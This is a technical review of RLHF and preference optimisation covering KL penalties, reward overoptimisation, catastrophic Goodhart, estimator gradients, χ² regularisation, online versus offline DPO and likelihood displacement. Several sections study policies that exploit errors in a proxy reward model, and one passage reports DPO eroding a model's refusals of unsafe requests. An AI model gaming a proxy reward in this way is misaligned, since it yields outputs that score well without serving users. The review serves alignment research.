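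Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found evidence for the premise. They built a model of the text in the reward model's training data and called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that this text model ruled out. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those with unsupported ones. Part of this difference may come from the stage of training, since unsupported answers appeared mostly later.

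The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, whose answers may differ from those in the reward model's training data. It therefore discourages a move towards answers that the data covers well as much as an equally large move towards unfamiliar ones. Dai and colleagues instead assign the lowest possible value to tokens that the data doesn't support and leave all other values unchanged. They report that this prevents overoptimisation better than the KL penalty in simulations with a gold reward model.

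### Penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner but did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL. It did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other PPO experiments, though they warn that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

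A calculation suggests why the penalty and early stopping might be so similar. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, PPO already limits how far each step moves from the previous policy. In an idealised version, each step maximises expected reward minus $b$ times the KL from the previous policy. The solution multiplies every probability by $e^{r/b}$ and renormalises. After $n$ steps, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/b}$, which is the optimum for a KL penalty with β = $b/n$. In the three-answer example from the introduction, two steps with $b$ = 1 give the optimal policy for β = 0.5.

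The penalty did change the proxy reward at a given KL, so PPO does not follow this path exactly in practice. Gao and colleagues also say they do not know why PPO's limit on each step seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later evidence mostly fits the comparison with early stopping. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics until its score on the AIME24 competition peaked. They then continued training with a KL penalty towards that best checkpoint. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, the score still fell, but later. With β = 1, it stayed stable, but the model stopped improving. These runs used verifiable rewards, so the decline came from poor generalisation to new problems, not from errors in a reward model. A matched comparison at equal KL, using a learned reward, would better test Gao and colleagues' result.

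### A reward model that makes the penalty unnecessary

If the KL penalty helps by keeping the policy away from overrated answers, it should be unnecessary when the reward model overrates nothing. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to build such a reward model. They use an ordinary reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers. They then adjust the model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference policy's answers, while still fitting the human comparisons. Repeating this lowers the scores of answers that the comparisons do not support.

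They then used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Another language model compared its summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The starting model won 25.6% of these comparisons. With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the results much worse. However, the runs with and without the penalty ended at very different distances from the starting model, so they do not show whether early stopping would have worked as well as the penalty. Removing the penalty did no harm with the pessimistic reward model, and the policy did well at a KL of 114, so a large KL is not harmful in itself.

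The pessimistic model's 40.8% is hardly better than the ordinary method's 40.2%, so this is evidence that the penalty is unnecessary, not that it lowers performance much. The theory behind the pessimistic method covers only best-of-N policies. Best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats from the model it samples from, so the theory does not explain why the reward model remained reliable much further away.

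### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL divergence weights each answer's log probability ratio by the policy's probability of giving that answer. An answer that is still rare after training therefore adds little to the KL, even if it has become far more likely.

Suppose that training raises one answer's probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$ and scales down all the others equally. The KL is

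$$10^{-3}\log 10^{6} + 0.999\log 0.999 \approx 0.0138 - 0.0010 \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}.$$

If the answer has a proxy score of 10,000 and the others average about zero, the mean proxy reward rises by 10. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β exceeded about 780. True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the policy's answers come from the same distribution as before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen whenever the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. For any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. To construct one, raise the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$. These answers then contribute at least $c$ to the mean, and the KL is at most about

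$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. For example, let $P(\text{score} > t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. Raising $t$ from 10,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.020 nats to 0.0003, while the mean score still rises by about 15 in both cases. If heavy-tailed errors cause the high scores and true quality is light-tailed, true quality stays close to that of the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen even when KL is capped, but not when the reward is bounded.

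The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. PPO can reinforce only answers it has sampled, and it would almost never sample an answer with probability $10^{-9}$.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. A smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters also gave approximately normal scores to random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers, and had a log probability of about −1,340. Giving that sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the mean score by only about 0.02.

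These measurements suggest light tails but do not rule out heavy ones. A sample of 16,000 answers would almost certainly not include an answer with a probability of $10^{-9}$, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

### Why quality can fall even with light tails

Light tails make Gao and colleagues' results harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if an answer's true quality and the reward model's error are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

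This is because the optimal policy weights answers by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If the quality $V$ and the error $X$ are independent under the reference model, weighting by $e^{X/\beta}$ does not change the distribution of $V$. The policy then has the same quality as if the reward model were perfect, although it moves further from the reference model. This argument requires the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ to be finite for every β, as it is for normally distributed errors.

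Quality does fall in practice, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is the independence assumption, because answers with large reward errors may activate features of the reward model that are associated with poor quality.

A simple case shows how much independence matters. Suppose 99% of the reference model's answers have a true quality drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are gibberish with a true quality of −1. The reward model's scores for gibberish are correct on average, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The optimal policies are as follows.

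| β | Share of gibberish | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.67 | 6% | 1.72 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 3.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 99.7% | 10.98 | −0.99 |

All the errors are light-tailed and average zero for both kinds of answer. Quality still collapses, because the highest scores come from the kind of answer that the reward model judges less reliably. Dai and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since their proxy was much less accurate on unsupported answers.

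Kwa and colleagues note other possible explanations. OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Measuring the size of the error at each level of gold reward, on answers from both before and after the peak, would test the independence assumption directly.

### Training code that applies a different penalty

All these arguments assume that training follows the gradient of the stated objective. Many runs do not. Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over all possible answers, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. Write $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the ratio of a sampled token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, list three common estimators, which John Schulman proposed in 2020:

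$$K_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and 0.25 under the policy has $K_1 = -0.69$, $K_2 = 0.24$ and $K_3 = 0.31$. $K_1$ equals the KL on average, but it can be negative for a single token. $K_3$ adds $\rho - 1$ to $K_1$. This term averages zero over tokens drawn from the policy, so $K_3$ also equals the KL on average, but it is never negative and usually varies less than $K_1$. The average of $K_2$ only approximates the KL.

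An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. For an estimator $k$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Code that adds $k$ to the loss computes only $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]$. Code that subtracts $k$ from the reward computes only $\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$.

For $K_1$ in the loss, the reference model is constant, so

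$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla K_1] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The penalty therefore has no effect on average for any β and only adds noise. Subtracting $K_1$ from the reward, as InstructGPT and other early RLHF systems did, gives the correct gradient because the missing term is zero.

GRPO adds $K_3$ to the loss. Since $\nabla\rho = -\rho\,\nabla\log\pi$, the average gradient for one token is

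$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, known as the forward KL, which penalises different changes from the standard KL. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens and has one adjustable logit. If the reference model gives each token 50% and the policy gives one of them 99%, the forward KL's gradient is about 11 times as large as the standard KL's. If the policy gives 50% to a token that the reference model produces one time in a million, the forward KL's gradient is 0.5, compared with 3.5 for the standard KL. GRPO's penalty is therefore relatively weak against moves towards answers that the reference model hardly ever gave, which are the moves most likely to mislead a learned reward model.

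Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty computed separately for each token in the loss also ignores how an early token changes the text that follows, and therefore the KL of every later token. Using $K_2$ in the loss gives the right gradient for the current token but still ignores this effect on later ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues found that scores fell with $K_2$ just as they did with $K_3$, so the reversed direction of the KL probably did not cause the fall.

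Moving the penalty into GRPO's reward creates a new problem, because GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If all the answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only in their KL terms, and the division cancels β, so the penalty acts at full strength however small β is. Yao and colleagues avoid this by adding the current and later KL penalties after the division.

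In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured the practical effects by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with verifiable rewards. Their algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
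| $K_3$ in reward | Correct minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

The collapse with $K_3$ in the reward makes sense, because the subtracted term encourages the policy to drop tokens that the reference model uses.

Of the two stable settings, $K_1$ in the reward gave better results than $K_3$ in the loss. With β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. It is less clear that the correct gradient caused the improvement, because the same β gives penalties of different strength in the two settings, and lower values of β gave better results in both. Policies trained with $K_3$ in the loss also stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL. Tuning β separately for each setting would make the comparison fairer.

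In another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no penalty worked best. But the penalty helped when Shah and colleagues trained on answers from older versions of the policy, as large systems often do to save time. Some of those runs became unstable without it. The rewards were verifiable, so this benefit did not come from limiting the effects of reward-model errors. Nobody appears to have repeated these comparisons with a learned reward model, where the penalty would also have to protect against such errors.

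### Penalties with stronger guarantees

The χ² divergence, which is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the policy, minus one, penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL. Raising an answer's probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-3}$ adds about $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-9} = 1{,}000$ to the χ² divergence but only 0.013 nats to the KL. With a weight of 0.05, the χ² penalty would be about 50, well above the gain of 10 in proxy reward. The optimal policy would raise the answer's probability only to about $10^{-4}$.

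*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) brings this idea to offline training with a method called χPO. If one adds half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty and repeats the derivation of DPO, the log probability ratio becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The extra term is tiny when an answer has become less likely and dominates when it has become much more likely. The policy can therefore fit a given difference in reward with a smaller increase in probability than under DPO.

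The main terms of the paper's bound on how far the trained policy falls short of a good policy are

$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + 2\beta C + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

where ε is the statistical error from learning on limited comparisons and $C$ measures how well the reference model covers the good policy's answers, with larger values meaning worse coverage. A larger β holds the policy back, which increases $2\beta C$, but it also limits the harm from errors, which reduces $4\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Setting β to $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ brings the total to $8\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. Developers cannot calculate this value for a real model, because they do not know the coverage of a policy that they have yet to find.

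In practice, the advantage has been small or absent. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty beat their KL penalty by less than the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues wrote their own implementation of χPO because they could not obtain the original code. On summarisation, their version won 39.2% of comparisons, against 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty. On writing positive film reviews, where they knew the true reward, it scored 92.8, against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO.

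One reason may be that successful policies are too far from the reference model for these guarantees to be useful. By Jensen's inequality, one plus the χ² divergence is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Xu and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy had a KL of 9.2, so its χ² divergence was at least 9,900. The earlier Cauchy-Schwarz bound then allows the reward model's average error on the policy's answers to be about 100 times its typical error on the reference model's answers. That policy still raised the win rate from 25.6% to 40.2%, so real reward models must generalise far better than the worst case that the χ² penalty guards against.

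## Why do methods with the same theoretical optimum give different models?

In the idealised theory, RLHF with a separate reward model and DPO lead to the same policy. In practice, online training on the policy's own answers usually gives a better model than offline training, probably for at least two reasons. Fresh ratings cover the answers the policy now gives, and a reward model seems to learn more from a limited set of comparisons than a policy does. DPO can also lower the probability of the answers that people preferred, which may widen the gap.

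### The gap in a controlled comparison

In the comparison described in the introduction, Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both offline and online training. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version learned directly from about 93,000 comparisons. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same supervised model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new pair. Both versions took the same number of gradient steps with the same hyperparameters.

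With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's. The gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the training data. Adding an online round to a policy already trained with offline DPO improved it more than a second pass over the original comparisons did. The online round used no new human labels, and its reward model had been trained on the same comparisons as the policy.

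The gain from the extra round is puzzling because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. The gain must therefore come from using the same information better. GPT-4o's preferences do not explain it, since the extra round also improved an objective that combines fit to the training data with KL divergence from the reference model.

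One remaining difference is that the KL penalty in the extra round tied the policy to the offline DPO policy instead of the original reference model. As with the repeated PPO steps described earlier, two rounds would have the same effect as halving β if each reached its optimum, so the matching control would be offline DPO with half the β. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO at length, so a better choice of β probably does not explain the whole gain.

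### How fresh the answers have to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often training refreshed the copy of the policy that generates answers. Offline training used only answers from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fully online training refreshed the copy after every update, and semi-online training did so every 5, 10 or 100 updates. The experiments used verifiable rewards for mathematics and an existing reward model for ordinary chat prompts.

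| Training | Math500 accuracy (verifiable rewards) | AlpacaEval win rate (reward model) | ArenaHard score (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refresh every 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

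The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length, and GPT-4o judged both chat tests. Semi-online training mostly matched fully online training, so the answers need not come from the latest policy. On the chat prompts, though, refreshing the policy that generates answers only every 100 updates made training too unstable, probably because 32 updates were enough to cover all 1,000 prompts. GRPO and online DPO use very different losses, yet their results were much closer to each other than to those of offline DPO.

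Every refresh also brings new ratings, so the online runs had more feedback as well as fresher answers. The results do not show how much each contributed.

The gap may also shrink as models grow. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the correct program from a short list of candidates, using verifiable rewards. Online training mattered less as model size increased. At 14 billion parameters, DPO was competitive with the full online method and used less than a fifth of the compute. These models judge answers instead of writing them, so the trend may not carry over to chatbots. Swamy and colleagues found a gap at every model size they tested, but their largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters.

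### Better coverage

Offline training can produce a policy that favours answers nobody has rated. In the earlier example, where the data compared only answers A and B, a policy that gave the unrated answer C 99.8% of the time still minimised the DPO loss. DPO computes its log ratios only on answers in the data, so its loss doesn't penalise the shift to C. An online method would sample C almost every time, and its KL penalty would reflect the policy's distance of 1.08 nats from the reference model. Swamy and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Yuda Song and colleagues that, for this reason, offline methods such as DPO need stronger coverage than online methods.

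If this were the full explanation, adding a KL penalty computed on fresh samples to DPO should close the gap. Swamy and colleagues report that in earlier experiments the penalty did not fully close it. They also point out that both sides of their own comparison used the same regulariser. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the answers in its training pairs, so the same formula constrains the policy more effectively when those pairs come from the policy's own samples.

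Another of their experiments supports the coverage explanation. Swamy and colleagues replaced the main experiment's comparisons, which involved summaries from many different models, with pairs sampled only from the supervised model, the policy's starting point. GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO starting from the supervised model then did about as well as offline DPO, although the change of labeller may have helped close the gap. A further online round from the offline DPO policy still improved it, which poor coverage in the original data cannot easily explain.

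*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes as the policy improves. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 1%. Then only 2% of sampled pairs compare it with a different answer. If the first update raises its probability to 30%, 42% of pairs do, so the next batch has about 21 times as many comparisons that show how good the answer is.

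They prove a version of this for policies proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, where $\phi$ lists known features of an answer and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $C$ measure how badly the starting policy covers the target policy, let $R$ be a limit on the size of $\theta$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable error in $\theta$. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

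$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{online: } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

The offline figure is a worst case. For $C = 400$, $R = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions give 40,000 and about 2,300. The omitted constants run into the thousands, so the formulas are useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning how much data to collect. Online training still needs enough comparisons to overcome poor coverage at the start, but after that, extra precision requires far fewer additional comparisons.

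Carefully designed offline data could provide some of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues prove that mixing the policy's samples with a fixed set of answers, chosen to cover all the features well, removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. They did not test this method in their experiments with language models.

Experiments have compared ordinary online and offline DPO on summarisation and chat. On summarisation, online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO, trained five times on the first round's pairs, soon levelled off and then declined. On chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 32.0%. Online DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, and three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3%. But the online runs received new labels in each round, so part of their advantage may come from having more labels. An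 offline run with as many labels on the starting policy's answers would separate the effect of extra labels from the effect of training online.

Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true rater labels every new batch. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, a reward model fitted to the old comparisons supplied the new labels, so the theorem does not explain why the extra round helped. The theorem fits Lanchantin and colleagues' set-up better, because the same checker or reward model rated new answers throughout. Explaining their results does not require a reward model that learns more than the policy, since their experiments did not train one.

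### Limits on what the models can represent

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* drops this assumption and analyzes the case of unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class does not contain the best policy, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and even online DPO can do worse than RLHF. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy class contains the best policy, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both have equivalent limits, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both.

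Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, agree with these predictions. RLHF beat online DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. Online DPO beat RLHF when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. The researchers imposed these limits deliberately, so the experiments show that such limits can matter, but not how often they matter in large models.

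Swamy and colleagues' comparison, where the reward model and the policy had almost the same architecture, is closest to the case of equivalent limits. But the result for online DPO again assumes labels from the true rater, so it cannot explain a gain from labels that a reward model supplies.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than generating

A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time and has to allow for everything that might follow. Suppose that answers have two tokens, and that the reward is 1 if the second token is right and 0 otherwise. The first token, A or B, does not affect the reward. But the reference model goes on to give the right second token 90% of the time after A and only 10% of the time after B. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each first token by the average of $e^r$ over what follows:

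$$\text{A: } 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55, \qquad \text{B: } 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.17.$$

If the reference model picks A as the first token half the time, the optimal policy picks it 68% of the time. The reward model only has to learn a rule about the second token. The policy also has to learn a value for every possible first token, and those values depend on the reference model's probabilities as well as on the reward.

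Swamy and colleagues propose that online training does better because it searches a smaller set of policies. Fitting a reward model finds a simple reward that agrees with the comparisons, and the online stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

Their measurements support the premise. A reward model predicted preferences on held-out pairs better than a DPO policy trained from the same starting point on the same data, and it chose better summaries in best-of-N. Reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well as ones of equal size, as one would expect if good summaries are easy to recognise. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples by adding new prompts hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the simpler idea that extra samples just make the optimisation easier.

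*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also proves that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. In its example, answers have $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the part of the reward being learned. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of DPO's implied reward is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model can achieve an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO doesn't benefit from having few relevant features because the values it must learn depend on both the reward and the reference model's behaviour.

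This proof covers only a limited range of data sizes. With $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 10$ and 33,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, DPO's lower bound is 0.12 and the reward model's upper bound is 0.05, which favours the reward model. With a million comparisons, the bounds are 0.004 and 0.009, so the theorem no longer shows which method is better. The reward model in the proof also uses a penalty that favours rewards with few features, which ordinary reward-model training does not. In the GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, standard reward models still outperformed DPO as data became scarcer.

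If judging is easier than generating, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. An extra online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary a new summary reproduces in order. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The online round brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

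Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed data set covers them better, and the coverage account also predicts a smaller gap. For ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict overlap with a reference summary that was not in its input. If its scores were poor for that reason, training on them would not help, whichever explanation is correct.

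Varying the amount of data does not settle the question either. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish with unlimited data, but they found it roughly constant over the range they tested. They suggest that the reward model may learn a more complicated reward as data grow, which would keep the gap from shrinking. Because their explanation fits both a constant gap and a shrinking one, this measurement gives it little support.

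A more informative experiment would vary two things independently: whether the answers come from the original data or the current policy, and whether the labels come from the true rater or from a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. With the number of labels held constant, the source of the answers should matter most if the coverage account is right. If reward models learn more from the same comparisons, their labels should help even on the original answers.

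### When preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log probability ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference rises by 2, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(0.2) = 0.598$. But the preferred answer is now 37% as likely as it was, and the probability lost by both answers has moved to answers outside the pair.

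Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same sentence in slightly different words, but they showed that probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, the model answered a single prompt with one word, saying whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the preferred word, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".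 So displacement does not require long answers, conflicting examples or a large data set.

The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and each token's logit is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector. Their explanation is that, with the token vectors held fixed, DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in a similar direction.

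For example, suppose the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The first coordinate roughly measures how negative a word is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −1), which points away from negative words in general.

| Token | Change in logit per step | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 85% | 53% | 13% |
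| Never (rejected) | −3 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | 46% | 87% |

"No" beats "Never" by a wider margin after each step, as the comparison asked, but the model ends up saying "Yes".

### Why similar answers pull each other down

The same conflict can arise between whole answers. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A DPO update moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

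$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The preferred answer therefore becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $g_w\cdot g_l = 2$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 5$, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by −1 and that of the rejected answer by −3. The margin between them rises by $\|g_w-g_l\|^2 = 2$, so the loss still falls. Yuan and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement.

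Razin and colleagues derive a measure with the same form that is easier to compute, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the network's hidden vectors over the tokens of each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as free parameters, which ignores how the network produces them. The score still identified the examples that caused most displacement in two common preference data sets, while other measures of similarity did not.

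Another cause is what Ren and Sutherland (2025) call the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down rejected answers that the policy hardly ever gives. Suppose that each answer has its own logit and that training only lowers one answer's log-probability. One gradient step of size 1 then raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability, so the most likely answer gains most, as the first comparison in this table shows.

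| Answer | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the rare answer D also makes B and C less likely, even though they weren't rejected, whereas pushing down the common answer A makes all the others more likely. In DPO, the upward push on the preferred answer would cancel these side effects if each answer had its own logit. But once two answers differ in an early token, the model chooses their later tokens in different contexts. The upward push then no longer cancels the push on the rejected answer's later tokens, and shared parameters can spread the effects of that push to the preferred answer.

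### Refusals and remedies

Displacement can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. As in the "No" and "Never" example, the direction from one refusal to a differently worded one may have little to do with refusing.

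A common remedy adds a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability. The update direction becomes $(1+a)\,g_w - g_l$, where $a$ is the relative strength of the added term. In the numerical example, the preferred answer stops losing probability at $a = 1$, but the margin then grows by 1 instead of 2. At $a = 2$, both answers gain equally and the margin does not grow, because raising one of two answers this similar also raises the other.

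Removing the pairs with high CHES scores avoids this trade-off. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, this filtering prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than the added term did. But some of the removed pairs may show fine distinctions that a developer wants the model to learn.

The added term may also be unnecessary in online training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried it in online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and found no benefit. They attribute this to their preferred answers not losing much probability even without the term. Those runs used verifiable rewards, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution.

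One of Kim and colleagues' 2026 methods trains the policy to match the probability with which a reward model prefers one answer to the other. Its loss is lowest at a finite margin, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the margin widens. The method's AlpacaEval win rate was lower than DPO's both on fixed data (36.5% compared with 41.3%) and with fresh answers (44.0% compared with 45.4%). These scores measure the quality of answers rather than displacement, and a policy can still reach a finite margin by making both answers less likely.

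### Does displacement cause the online advantage?

Online training can correct displacement because it samples the answers that have gained probability. After two steps in the "No" and "Never" example, 23% of fresh pairs would contain one "No" and one "Yes". If the rater prefers "No", one step on such a pair would bring the probability of "No" back to 89%. The data for offline DPO would never include a "Yes". Squeezing should also be less of a problem in online training, because the rejected answers are ones the policy is likely to give.

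Two answers from the same policy are often similar, which makes entanglement worse. Razin and colleagues analyzed and ran experiments on pairs sampled from the model itself as well as pairs from fixed data sets, and their results show that fresh samples don't guarantee that training will avoid displacement.

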